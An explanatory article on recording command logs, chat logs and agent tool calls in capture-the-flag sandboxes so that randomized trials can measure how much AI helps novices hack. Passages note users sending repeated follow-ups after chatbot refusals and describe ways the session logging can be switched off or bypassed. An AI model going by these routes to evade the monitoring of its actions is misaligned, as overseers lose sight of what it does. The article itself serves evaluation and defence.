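# Command logs and process data from capture-the-flag platforms in AI uplift experiments

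## What do command logs add to a count of captured flags?

An uplift experiment measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, then compare the results. To test whether AI makes cyberattacks easier, they ask participants to break into computers set up for the exercise. Researchers can score the exercise by counting who got in. If they also record every command each participant typed and when, they can reconstruct how far each person got and by what route.

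Uplift is the improvement that access to an AI system causes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who have run uplift experiments, and report that the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models. The word is a little misleading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" sounds like a gain, although a treatment's effect can be zero or negative, and that OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one version of a model to the next, without reference to human performance.

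The AI group works with the system under test, and the control group works without it, usually with a search engine. In a careful design, the AI group also has the search engine, so the groups differ only in access to the AI system. Participants are assigned at random, so skill, patience and prior knowledge even out if the groups are large enough, and a difference too large to be luck suggests that the AI caused it. The size of that difference depends on what the control group may use. Paskov's interviewees described some studies that allow only basic web search and others that provide a human expert. An AI system that looks impressive compared with a search engine may add little compared with an expert.

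### The exercise and its records

Most of these hacking exercises follow the capture-the-flag (CTF) format. Each challenge is built around a weakness in a computer system, and solving it reveals a secret string of text, the flag, which the participant submits as proof. The flag can be a password from the target machine. Each participant works in an identical copy of a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual machines (computers that exist only in software), with one machine to attack from and one or more deliberately vulnerable machines to attack. Participants do much of the work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands and prints the results.

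*Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of games at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that illustrate what a player does. The player first scans the network with nmap, a tool that lists the services running on each machine. The player then opens Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, and uses one that fits a vulnerable service to get into the machine. That machine holds a private key for logging in to a second machine, but a passphrase protects the key, so the player runs a program that tries dictionary words until one works. The player then uses the key to connect to the second machine. Each of these steps is a stage.

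Outcome data record what the player achieved, such as flags, points and stages completed. Process data are time-stamped records of how the player worked, whether or not the player captured a flag. The main kind is the command log, which in the Masaryk games recorded the text of each command, the time, and the machine and folder in which the player typed it. An uplift experiment can also record the participant's chats with the AI system, the actions of an AI system that runs tools itself, and the time of every flag submission. Švábenský and colleagues note that an instructor who sees only a wrong flag learns that the student has not solved the challenge, but not how the student approached it.

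### Two failures with the same score

Suppose two hypothetical participants, Mira and Tomas, both score zero on a four-stage challenge like the one above, with a two-hour limit and a single flag on the last machine. Mira runs nmap without giving it an address to scan (a mistake that appears 14 times in the Masaryk logs), then scans the wrong machine, and is still scanning when time runs out. Tomas scans correctly, gets into the first machine, cracks the passphrase, and spends his last twenty minutes trying to connect to the second machine under the wrong username.

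Now suppose that Mira is typical of the control group and Tomas of the AI group. By the count of flags, the AI system has given no uplift at all, and anyone who assesses its risk from the count will conclude that it does not help novices hack. The logs support a more worrying reading. With AI, people get through three stages and stop at one small obstacle. A slightly better model, another hour or a friend who knows the login command would turn a group of failures into a group of successes, while Mira's group would still have everything ahead of it. (Two people alone would prove nothing, of course, since Tomas may simply be the better hacker.)

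Completing three of four stages does not amount to three quarters of the danger. If the AI system helps everyone reach a stage that nobody can complete, the number of successful attacks does not change. So the logs show where people stop, but the assessor still has to judge how hard the remaining stages would be. That judgment is easy in Tomas's case, though in other cases it may be most of the problem.

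A biology laboratory study produced a result close to the invented case. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted procedures that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, 77 of them could use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 could use the internet but no chatbots. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. But when the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group had got past each one, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

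That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps within a task run in sequence. Anyone who passed the fifth step had also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the count for later steps. A statistical model that accounted for this order estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to eventually finish. This is plausible, but the trial stopped after eight weeks and did not test it.

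Why not simply plant more flags, one for each stage, and go on counting? It would help, but only at the points that the designer thought of beforehand. Hong and colleagues had registered an intermediate milestone for every task before the trial, and these lay so late in the procedures that they did little to separate people who had made good early progress from people who had made almost none. An extra flag also lets participants know that they are on the right track, which a real target would not do. With a command log, researchers can divide the work into stages as finely as they like, and can do so afterwards. (That freedom has a price: somebody who chooses the stages after seeing the results can choose the ones that flatter a conclusion.)

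The count is also of little use when everyone succeeds. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave challenges from an earlier human trial to Claude Code, an agent (an AI system that runs commands itself instead of only advising a person). Human participants with the chatbots of August 2025 had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. The agent solved every one in under an hour, from plain instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. If an AI group had such an agent, nearly all of its members would probably capture these flags, and two systems that solved the challenges in very different ways would earn the same score.

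### Four questions for process data

A count of captured flags does not show at which stage AI helps, whether it changes the method or only the speed, whether it shortens dead ends or creates them, or whether participants kept to their assigned condition.

The stage at which AI helps matters because some attackers cannot begin, while others stall when they have to turn a weakness into a working attack. An AI system that helps only with the beginning increases the number of people who attempt attacks, and one that helps with the harder middle stage lets more capable attackers do more. For example, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that novices' gains were strongest on the opening questions of an attack.

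Command logs can help show whether AI made participants faster or let them use a different method, which finishing times alone can't show. Suppose the AI group finishes in half the time. If its members typed the same commands in the same order and only looked things up faster, an attacker without AI would just need more hours. If they used an attack they could never have found or written themselves, more time wouldn't be enough for an attacker without AI.

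An experiment outside hacking illustrates the difference. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report how five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 scientific papers, using an agent in half the sessions. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and would have taken longer. But the participants said that in 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, they only started it up and it did the rest. In most of the aided sessions, then, they had handed over the task rather than worked faster themselves.

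A dead end is a line of attack that a participant keeps pursuing even though it cannot lead to the flag. A chatbot can cut one short by pointing out that the service is not vulnerable. It can also create one by confidently recommending an attack on the wrong service, and a participant who trusts it may lose an hour. If the chatbot also saves the participant an hour on another dead end, the two effects cancel out in the total time. In the biology trial, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group but did not request the right ones any more often, because the models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences and reagents.

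Nadgir and colleagues compared how agents and people dealt with obstacles, which become dead ends only if there is no way past them and the agent or person carries on regardless. The agents left 2 of 114 obstacles unresolved and the humans left 11 of 60, but these totals overstate the agents' advantage because many of their obstacles were of a kind that the humans did not record, such as missing tools on a machine without a screen. The agents' lead was much smaller in the 39 cases where an agent and a person met the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11 of these, the person did in 6, and 22 were ties.

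Records of prompts and tool use also help researchers check who used AI. The comparison assumes that the control group did not, but its members can easily get access to a chatbot. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who do not receive the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's laptops and network, but in the exit survey 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, though the survey could identify only people who admitted using AI. Members of the AI group may also hardly use the AI system. Both problems tend to reduce the measured uplift.

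### From the classroom to the experiment

Command logging developed in cybersecurity teaching. An instructor can walk around a small class and look at the screens, but this does not work in a large class or a remote one. Švábenský and colleagues collected 4,439 commands from 50 players over four sessions, with most of the data coming from remote sessions. They could see, for instance, that players asked to scan for open ports had 13 times chosen an option that turns the port scan off. An instructor who notices this can step in and explain.

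An uplift researcher who stepped in to help would spoil the experiment. Instructors want to know what their students did and where they need help, but the researcher wants to know how the same people would have done without the AI system. This is a causal question, which the teaching tools were not built to answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests wording the causal claim this way: in a given population, assignment to a given kind of AI access caused a change of a given size in a given result, compared with a stated alternative. It also recommends collecting data on mechanisms, meaning how the AI system's output led people to act as they did.

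Random assignment makes a causal claim possible, but comparing only the participants whose logs show they reached a given stage can invalidate that claim. Suppose each group has 40 people. In the control group, 10 get past the scan and 8 of those break into the first machine. In the AI group, 30 get past the scan and 15 of those break in. The safe comparison includes everyone in each group, and it shows that the AI system nearly doubled the number of break-ins, from 8 of 40 to 15 of 40. Among only those who got past the scan, 80% of the control group and 50% of the AI group broke in, which makes the AI system look harmful at that stage. These subsets aren't comparable, because the AI system brought weaker participants to a stage that only strong ones reach unaided.

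Command logs also miss what happens outside the shell. Švábenský and colleagues acknowledge that their logs can indicate a problem without explaining it, and that a player may be searching the web, asking another person or using a graphical program while no commands are logged. This gap is tolerable in teaching, but an uplift experiment is testing the conversation with the AI system, most of which takes place outside the shell. A player who enters nothing for ten minutes and then types a flawless command may have thought hard, read a good manual or asked a chatbot. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live 24-hour CTF, therefore also recorded the participants' prompts and the AI system's replies.

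## How is a participant's command line recorded?

Software can record a participant's command line at several points between the first keypress and the result on the screen. Recording keystrokes captures every typing error. Recording each line when the participant presses Enter gives a clean list of commands but no results. Recording everything the screen displays includes the results, but someone then has to find the commands in the recording.

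Cybersecurity teaching offers tools for all of these. They differ in how well they preserve what an uplift researcher needs: the text of each command, the time, the output (what the command printed) and the return code. The return code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and zero normally means no error.

| Method | Command text | Time | Output | Return code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell history file | Yes | Only if switched on | No | Only if added |
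| Keystroke logger (ttylog) | After reconstruction | Only in a modified version | Yes | No |
| Terminal recording (asciinema) | As displayed; keystrokes optional | Yes | Yes | For the whole session only |
| Copies of input and output (Labtainers) | Input to chosen programs | For each run of a program | From chosen programs | No |
| Command hook (Masaryk toolset) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Methods from the classroom

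The record that needs the least setup is one that Linux already makes. Bash, the most common Linux shell, keeps a list of past commands that the user can recall with the up arrow, and saves it in a file named `.bash_history`. By default, this file contains no times, and Bash writes to it only when the shell closes. The file's owner can also edit or delete it. Each file stays on the machine where Bash wrote it, so a researcher with 80 sandboxes has to gather the files from all of them and work out how they fit together.

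EDURange, a set of exercises on rented cloud machines, gets more information from the same source. *The EDURange Framework and a Movie-themed Exercise in Network Reconnaissance* (Weiss, Mache and Locasto, 2017) describes how instructors can open each student's Bash history at any time, with a timestamp and a return code for every command.

Keystroke loggers copy more than the finished command. *Using Terminal Histories to Monitor Student Progress on Hands-on Exercises* (Mirkovic, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitoring system for DETERLab, a network of machines for security exercises. The system used ttylog, which copies every character going into or out of a terminal, the window in which the shell runs. If a student types `nmpa`, presses backspace twice and types `ap`, the log contains eight keypresses, and the analysis software has to work out that the student ran `nmap`.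 The up arrow is harder to deal with because it brings back an earlier command without the student retyping it.

The original ttylog recorded no times, so the researchers also ran snoopy, which records the time, user and folder whenever Linux starts a program. They matched the two logs line by line, but 53% of the lines ended up without a timestamp. One reason is that the shell carries out some commands itself, such as `cd` for changing folders, without starting a program for snoopy to record. Mirkovic and colleagues later dropped snoopy and modified ttylog to record the time, user, folder and terminal directly.

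They also lost whole records. They recovered logs from 38 of 41 students for an introductory exercise, but from only 17 of 40 for an exercise on the internet's address system. Some students had shut down their machines as soon as they had what they needed, before anyone had collected the logs. In an uplift experiment this would be worse than losing records at random, because the people who finish early are the most likely to shut down. If AI speeds people up, the AI group would lose more records than the control group, and would lose them from its most successful members. Experimenters can prevent this by arranging, before the first session, to save the logs somewhere that outlives the sandbox.

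Terminal recorders such as asciinema save a session as text with timings, which anyone can play back. The file is a list of events, each with a time and a code, such as "o" for output and "i" for input. The recorder captures all output, but keystrokes only if the user asks for them. Since version 3.0 (Kulik, 2025), the file can also hold the return code of the whole session, though not of each command. A recording is very good for finding out why one participant got stuck, but awkward for comparing 80 participants, because the software has to guess from the screen text where each command begins. The user can also pause the recording with a key combination, which the experiment's staff would need to disable.

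*Labtainers* (Irvine, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for exercises that run on the student's own computer. The system intercepts each command before Bash runs it. If the command starts a program chosen by the exercise's designer, the system adds a standard tool called `tee`, which copies the program's input and output into timestamped files. When the student stops the exercise, the system packs these files into an archive, which the student sends to the instructor. Curious students can find the files and the extra processes on their machines.

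Choosing the programs beforehand works well in a lesson, where the designer knows roughly what students will do. But in an uplift experiment, an AI system may suggest a tool that nobody expected, and the output would then be missing for just those participants whose method AI had changed.

Researchers can also combine methods. *Guarding against malicious biased threats (GAMBiT) datasets* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on cognitive bias with 61 hackers, most of them experienced. Each hacker spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. On each hacker's starting machine, the researchers logged keystrokes, saved clipboard text, and kept timestamped command histories. A script removed repeated and unnecessary keystrokes to make the logs readable. All the machines took their time from one clock, so the researchers could match keystrokes with network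 traffic and with the participants' hourly reports.

### The Masaryk toolset, step by step

Švábenský and colleagues wanted a record more compact than keystrokes and easier to gather than history files. Their toolset, which relies on a small feature of Bash, copies the whole line when the player presses Enter and immediately sends it off the machine.

After Bash reads a user's command, and before running it, Bash displays the text stored in a variable called PS0. If that text contains a command, Bash runs it and inserts its output into the text. The toolset sets PS0 to call `logger`, a standard program that writes a message to the system's log, so Bash runs `logger` before each command the player enters.

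PS0 was new when the toolset's designers adopted it. Dan Stromberg proposed the change in October 2015, and Bash's maintainer welcomed it (Ramey, 2015, *Re: $PS0 patch*). An older feature, the debug trap, could also run something before each command, but it runs once for every part of a compound line. If a player enters a line that lists some files, sorts the list and removes duplicates, the debug trap runs three times and PS0 runs once. One record per line is better for studying what people typed.

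When a player on the attacking machine types a command such as `nmap --help`, the logger writes it to the local log along with some details about where the player entered it. A background program forwards the entry using Syslog, a standard protocol for sending log messages between machines. Every machine in the sandbox has a second connection to a separate management network, which carries the entries so that logging does not interfere with the network the player is attacking. A Syslog server in the sandbox sends the entry, encrypted and signed, to a central store. If the connection fails, the machine holds its entries in memory and sends them later.

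The central store turns the entry into JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. With invented values, a record looks like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-05-12T14:31:07+02:00",
  "username": "root",
  "hostname": "attacker",
  "ip": "10.1.26.40",
  "wd": "/root",
  "cmd": "nmap --help",
  "cmd_type": "bash-command",
  "sandbox_id": "27"
}
```

The *timestamp* gives the date and time when the player entered the command, followed by the offset from universal time. The toolset can record it to the microsecond. It marks only the start of the command, so it doesn't distinguish a scan that ran for ten minutes from one that failed at once.

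The *username* is an account on the machine, not the player's name. Here it is `root`, the account with full administrator rights. If a player's records on a target machine change from an ordinary account to `root`, the player has probably gained those rights, which is often a stage of the attack.

*Hostname* and *ip* are the name and network address of the machine where the player entered the command. The toolset can run on every Linux machine in the sandbox, so a player's first record from a target machine is good evidence that the player broke into it.

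The *wd* field is the working directory, the folder the player was in. Without it, a command such as `cat notes.txt` is ambiguous, since several folders may contain a file of that name.

*Cmd* is the full command line, including all options and addresses. If one player scans the right machine and another scans the wrong one, their log entries differ only in this field, and perhaps only by one digit.

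*Cmd_type* separates commands typed in Bash from those typed in Metasploit. Metasploit has its own prompt, and Bash doesn't read what players type there, so Švábenský and colleagues wrote a separate logger for it. Metasploit accounted for 1,318 of the players' commands, or 30%. *Hands-on cybersecurity training behavior data for process mining* (Ošlejšek, Macák and Dočkalová Burská, 2023) reports almost the same share for two later exercises with 94 participants (2,491 of 8,160 commands). A Bash logger alone would have missed these commands, including those that launched the attacks.

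*sandbox_id* identifies the player's copy of the exercise, and is the only link between the record and a person. An uplift researcher would keep a separate list of each participant's sandbox and whether they were in the AI group or the control group. The researcher can then give an analyst the commands without saying which group they came from, although the commands themselves may reveal it.

The toolset runs on KYPO, Masaryk's cloud platform for such exercises. KYPO's documentation describes a path similar to the one above. Each log entry includes the number of its sandbox and of the pool that sandbox belongs to. The organiser has to switch on logging for each exercise. KYPO's *How to Use It* says that logging supports only Debian-based versions of Linux, and that an organiser who forgets to include the forwarding component will have no access to the logged data. Švábenský and colleagues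 checked by hand that commands arrived correctly, but do not report what share went missing. Before a trial, it would be sensible to type a known list of commands on every machine and count how many reach the store.

### What the log leaves out

Since the logger runs before the command does, it can't record the output or the return code. For Tomas, who had the wrong username, the log would contain a dozen similar connection commands. Their number suggests trouble, but the log would not contain "Permission denied", and a single failed attempt would look like a success. In an uplift experiment, this hides one of the main ways AI can hinder participants as well as help them. A chatbot may invent an option that a program doesn't have, and the resulting command looks as competent in the log as one that works.

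A second hook repairs much of this. Bash has another variable, PROMPT_COMMAND, and GNU's Bash manual states that Bash executes its contents just before each prompt, by which time the previous command has ended. Together, the two hooks might look like this, where `log_start` and `log_end` stand for short functions that call the logger:

```bash
PS0='$(log_start)'
PROMPT_COMMAND='log_end $?'
```

The symbol `$?` is the return code of the last command. The second record also has a timestamp, so the difference between the two timestamps is the command's duration. Both records need a shared identifier, such as the terminal and the command's number in the shell's history, so the analyst can pair them. Tomas's attempts would then appear as a series of connections that each ended within seconds and returned 255, the code for a failed connection.

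A return code shows only whether the program ran into an error. If Mira scans the wrong machine, `nmap` still runs normally and returns zero. The search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing, even though that may be what the participant wanted to know. To find out what an attack achieved, researchers also need the output. They could run a terminal recorder alongside the hooks, use the hooks' timestamps to find the relevant parts of the recording, and search only those. Metasploit would need its own second hook, because Bash shows no new prompt until the participant exits Metasploit.

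The toolset also records nothing that happens before the player presses Enter. A player who types half a command, deletes it and tries something else leaves only the final version. For teaching this is a small loss. In an uplift experiment it removes evidence of where the command came from, since a line that someone worked out slowly and a line pasted from a chatbot produce identical records. The time between commands is a poor substitute. Švábenský and colleagues found gaps of nearly zero both when players pasted commands and when they repeated an earlier one with the up arrow. A keystroke logger can tell these apart, and a record of the clipboard, like the one that Beltz and colleagues kept, contains the pasted text itself. (Keystroke loggers also pick up passwords, so they are more intrusive.)

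The log also omits control keys such as Ctrl+C, which stops a running program and which participants often press when they give up on something. Without it, the log shows when a participant began trying thousands of passwords but not when they gave up, so an hour of waiting on a hopeless attack may look the same as a minute of waiting and 59 minutes of reading. This matters a great deal if the experiment tests whether AI reduces the time participants spend on dead ends. The second hook also helps with this, because it records when the program ended, and Bash normally reports exit code 130 for a program stopped by Ctrl+C.

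The toolset also doesn't record what a player types in response to a program's prompts. If a program prompts for a password and the player guesses three times, the log contains only the command that started the program. Only a keystroke logger or a terminal recorder with keyboard input switched on can capture the guesses.

Scripts cause a similar problem, and a larger one for uplift experiments. Bash uses PS0 only for lines that a person enters at a prompt, so the log misses the commands inside a script. Suppose a control participant types 20 commands, while an AI participant saves a 20-line script written by a chatbot and runs it. The log has 20 records for the first participant and perhaps two for the second. Comparing the number of records in the two groups would then measure whether participants typed their commands or put them in scripts. Keeping a copy of every script that participants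 create would solve most of this. A tool like snoopy can also record the programs that each script starts, but not the commands that the shell carries out itself.

Command logs miss work done in browsers and graphical programs, which can also distort the comparison. An AI group might use the command line more because chatbots answer in commands, and it would then appear busier than a control group that got the same result using graphical programs. Recordings of screens or network traffic would capture the missing work, but they take up a lot of storage. Each of Beltz and colleagues' last two experiments, with 20 participants apiece, produced more than two terabytes of data.

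The same gap makes it hard to tell when a participant finished, since work may continue in a browser after the last command. Švábenský and colleagues measured playing time from the first command to the last and got a maximum of more than 19 hours in sessions that lasted about two, an error that one stray command can cause. An experiment should take finishing times from flag submissions and from a clear signal that the session has ended.

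The toolset works only on Linux, and its shell logger only in Bash. It therefore doesn't record the commands a participant runs after breaking into a Windows machine, which is usually a goal in attacks on company networks. If AI helps more people get that far, the AI group will have more missing data than the control group. Švábenský and colleagues suggest extending the method to PowerShell, a Windows shell. Zsh, another Linux shell, has its own hooks that run before and after each command.

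Even on Linux, an attack may open a bare shell on the target that shows no prompt and never uses PS0. Researchers can then fall back on recording the participant's starting machine more fully, because everything typed into a remote session passes through its keyboard and screen. Beltz and colleagues installed their keystroke logger only on the starting machine and relied on network traffic for the rest.

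The toolset cannot distinguish members of a team that shares a sandbox. If a team of four in the AI group captures a flag, the chatbot might have turned a beginner into a capable attacker, or the team's one expert might have ignored the chatbot and done all the work. EDURange gives each team member a separate account on the shared machine, which would put a different username on each member's records. But if two members gain administrator rights, both appear as `root`. Recording the terminal as well, as Mirkovic and colleagues later did, distinguishes them as long as each stays at their own terminal.

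Finally, a participant with administrator rights can switch the logging off. Švábenský and colleagues say an advanced trainee might do this, but the player in their published sample record is already `root` on the attacking machine. A participant can also switch it off by accident, by resetting the shell's settings or following a chatbot's instructions for doing so. Records that have reached the central store are safe, and the researchers expect an instructor to notice when new ones stop arriving. In an uplift experiment, however, a gap in the records could also mean that the participant is reading a chatbot's reply.

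Each machine could also send a signal every minute that depends on the same logging components. If commands stopped arriving but the signal continued, the participant would simply not be typing, whereas a missing signal would mean that the logging had failed or been disabled. A stronger protection is to make participants connect through a separate machine that they don't control and record the terminal there. Researchers who study real intruders need similar protection because they can't rely on them to leave the logging alone. *Beyond the Leak*, a study of what attackers do with stolen passwords, let attackers into decoy Linux systems behind a proxy (a machine that relays the connection) and captured their commands and keystroke timing.

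## What else must be recorded when participants can use AI?

A player without AI has to think of each command, remember it or look it up, so the command log is a fair guide to the player's strategy. A chatbot can do that work for a participant. Suppose Tomas describes a machine to the chatbot, gets back six commands and pastes them into the shell. His log looks like the work of a competent hacker who scanned the machine, chose an attack and broke in without a mistake. But the chatbot chose the attack, and the only evidence of that is in the chat.

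The same gap can make a participant look worse. If Tomas follows a chatbot suggestion that doesn't work, a researcher who has only the log would count the failed attempt against him.

Agents make this harder because they issue commands themselves. If an agent types in the participant's terminal, its commands have the same username, machine and folder as the participant's. Many agents instead start a new shell for each command, without a prompt. Bash then never uses PS0, the variable the Masaryk logger depends on. So the logger might record the agent's commands as the participant's or miss them entirely, depending on how the agent runs them.

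### Records from outside the shell

The most important addition is a chat log with every prompt, every full reply, and the time of each. The log should also record the exact model version and settings. Paskov and colleagues warn that a model, its safety filters or its configuration can change during a study, so that people in the same group no longer receive the same treatment. They rate this as a problem with little precedent in other kinds of trial.

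A chat log also records refusals and the follow-up messages after them, which appear in the command log only as a pause. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI system refused at least one request from half of the participants who had access to it, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up messages.

Experimenters should collect participants' AI chats automatically. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes AI-assisted competitions in which teams submitted their own conversation logs, code and agent records. The organisers used these records to confirm that a team had found a flag with AI rather than copied it, and excluded from their analysis any correct flag that lacked supporting steps. That rule is reasonable when everyone uses AI, but in an uplift experiment it would remove successes from the AI group for poor record-keeping without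 removing any from the control group.

When participants use an AI agent, researchers need a record of its tool calls. The model repeatedly requests actions, such as running a command or reading a file. The software around the model carries out each action and returns the result. Each entry should hold the request, the result, the start and end times, and whether a person approved the request. These entries supply the output and return codes that the Masaryk toolset lacks. They also include requests that the participant turned down, which never reach a shell.

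Much of the remaining work happens in browsers and other programs. *ASCEND CTA Study* (Gluck, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of five experts working on short CTF challenges, with nine recorders running on each expert's machine. One linked clicks and keypresses in the browser to the tab where they happened, so a researcher could tell a search from a visit to a manual. Another saved whatever the expert copied to the clipboard, and a keystroke logger covered every application.

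Network captures record the data that machines send each other, whichever program sent it, so they also cover attacks from graphical tools. Encryption hides the contents of that data, so Gluck and colleagues used unencrypted connections where they could, to keep logins and page requests readable. Commercial chatbots encrypt their traffic, so a capture would show that a participant contacted one but not what the messages contained.

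Flag submissions provide the time and text of every attempt, right or wrong. Logs on the target machines can make the timing more exact. In the ASCEND study, the web server logged the pages it delivered, including any flags on them, so a researcher can find when an expert first received a flag. If an expert received a flag at 2:00 but submitted it at 2:20, using the submission time would overstate how long they took by 20 minutes.

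Screen video captures everything visible, including search results and graphical programs, but is slow to review. No machine log contains the participant's aims, so researchers have to rely on notes, questionnaires or speech to learn them. The ASCEND experts spoke their thoughts aloud while they worked.

### A worked case: the GAMBiT experiments

The fullest example of recording human attackers comes from research on cognitive bias, not AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the ReSCIND programme to study how defenders might exploit attackers' biases. GAMBiT, one of the programme's projects, ran three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 participants in the first experiment and 20 in each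 of the others, for a total of 59, two fewer than in the team's later description. The researchers split these attackers by skill into an open and an expert division.

Over their two days, participants each worked alone in a copy of the company network. The network had about 40 virtual machines, sections for finance, sales and developers, and simulated employees who browsed the web and sent email. Everyone started from the same Kali Linux machine (a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools) and had broad orders to explore the network, find valuable systems and take sensitive files. The orders changed every four hours, and participants chose their own methods.

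In the first and third experiments, the network also contained triggers, which were items planted to provoke a particular bias. One trigger was a damaged login key. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3*, the data sheet for the third experiment, counts it as confirmation bias when an attacker treats failed attempts with such a key as "almost working".

The researchers kept seven kinds of record, most of which an uplift experiment could use:

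| GAMBiT record | Contents | Possible use in an uplift experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Packet captures | Traffic between machines, with times and contents | Confirming that an attack reached its target |
| Intrusion alerts | Warnings from Suricata, a program that watches for suspicious traffic | Comparing how conspicuous each group's attacks are |
| Keystrokes | Every keypress, and text copied to the clipboard | Separating typed commands from pasted ones |
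| Shell histories | Bash and Zsh commands in order, with times | Reconstructing the sequence of the attack |
| Operation notes | Participants' goals, findings and decisions | Comparing a participant's plan with the chatbot's |
| Hourly reports | Techniques intended and used; reasoning and mood in the last two experiments | Checking whether participants understood their own attack |
| Psychometric tests | Reflection, personality, appetite for risk, decision-making | Finding out whom AI helps most |

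The hourly reports could be especially useful when participants can use AI. In them, participants named the techniques they had intended to use and those they had used, taking the names from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If someone in an AI group had just gained administrator rights but couldn't name the technique, the strategy probably came from the chatbot.

Participants took the tests before the attack. One test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and measures whether people stop to think. Others cover personality (15 items), willingness to take risks (8 items), and resistance to misleading wording and sunk costs (24 items). People who accept the first answer that comes to mind may also accept a chatbot's first answer. This is a guess, but an uplift experiment could preregister and test it.

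One GAMBiT participant illustrates why researchers need several kinds of record. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) plots this participant's encounters with triggers over 16 hours. The participant never got far into the network, and the encounters appeared to increase towards the end. Fatigue and frustration may have made the participant more prone to bias, or the participant may not have come across the triggers earlier. Hourly mood reports could help test the first explanation, and records of where the participant went could help test the second.

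Even this careful project left some doubt about which participants were in which conditions. Beltz and colleagues state that the second experiment had no triggers and served as a baseline, but the experiment's data sheet, IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2*, lists seven triggers. The third experiment's sheet repeats the same paragraph, including the name "Experiment 2", so the text was probably copied between sheets. The second sheet's only hypothesis is about skill, which fits a run without triggers, so Beltz and colleagues are more likely to be right. An uplift experiment can avoid such doubts by storing each participant's condition and the AI model they used with the session records.

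Neither account lists chat logs, agent tool calls or browser histories, so an uplift experiment modelled on GAMBiT would have to add all three.

### Joining the records into one timeline

If a chatbot suggests a command and the participant runs it ten seconds later, a chat server clock that is 30 seconds ahead of the sandbox's will make the command appear to come first. The participant will then seem to have thought of it unaided. Errors of this size matter because the time between a suggestion and its use can be short. In the live CTF described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the median time from the assistant's suggestion to the participant's message with the resulting output was 23 seconds.

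GAMBiT's machines synchronised their clocks using the standard Network Time Protocol. The researchers also put identifiers into the file names. In `HSR2-P07-NET-20250112_143005.pcap`, for instance, HSR2 is the experiment, P07 the participant and NET the type of record, followed by the date and time. The participant number is essential because every copy of the network used the same internet addresses, so an address alone can't identify a participant. An uplift experiment also needs a session number, in case someone takes part on several days or has to restart.

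*Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes timing problems in studies that recorded more than 340 hours of hacking. A daylight-saving change once left some of the data an hour out because the machines had not updated properly. The early studies also did not properly record when each attack began, when it moved to a new stage, or when time ran out, so the researchers had to infer these times from participants' behaviour. They later added clear markers for these events.

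Recording everything in universal time avoids the clock changes of daylight saving. GAMBiT used US Eastern time, and its third experiment ran through the clock change of March 2025. The ASCEND study stored its machine data in universal time but its interview transcripts in US Central time, six hours behind, so anyone who joins the two must convert one of them.

Experimenters can check that the chat, browser and shell records are aligned by having the participant type the same unusual word into all three within a few seconds, at the start and end of each session. If the word's timestamps differ between records, the researchers can use the difference to correct them.

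Once the records share a clock and identifiers, software can sort them into one list. Here is an invented extract from Tomas's last twenty minutes, when he is using the wrong username:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:24 | Chat log | Reply suggests logging in as `admin` |
| 14:02:31 | Browser log | Tomas copies text from the chat tab |
| 14:02:33 | Keystroke log | Tomas pastes into the terminal |
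| 14:02:34 | Command log | `ssh -i id_rsa admin@10.1.26.23` |
| 14:02:36 | Command log, second hook | Return code 255 |
| 14:02:36 | Target's login log | Failed login for `admin` |

The command log alone shows that Tomas tried the wrong username, but the full timeline also shows that the chatbot gave it to him. If he never goes back to look for the right one, the AI group may lack the habit of checking an answer rather than knowledge of the login command.

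### Marking who issued each command

With these records, researchers can label each command as typed, pasted or run by an agent. The agent's commands are the easiest to label if researchers give the agent its own account and terminal, and match its tool calls to the command log by time and text. Account names no longer distinguish the agent from the participant once both have become `root`, but Linux's audit system can keep track of the account each originally logged in with. It can't do this on a target machine that they broke into, so researchers have to rely on the tool calls there.

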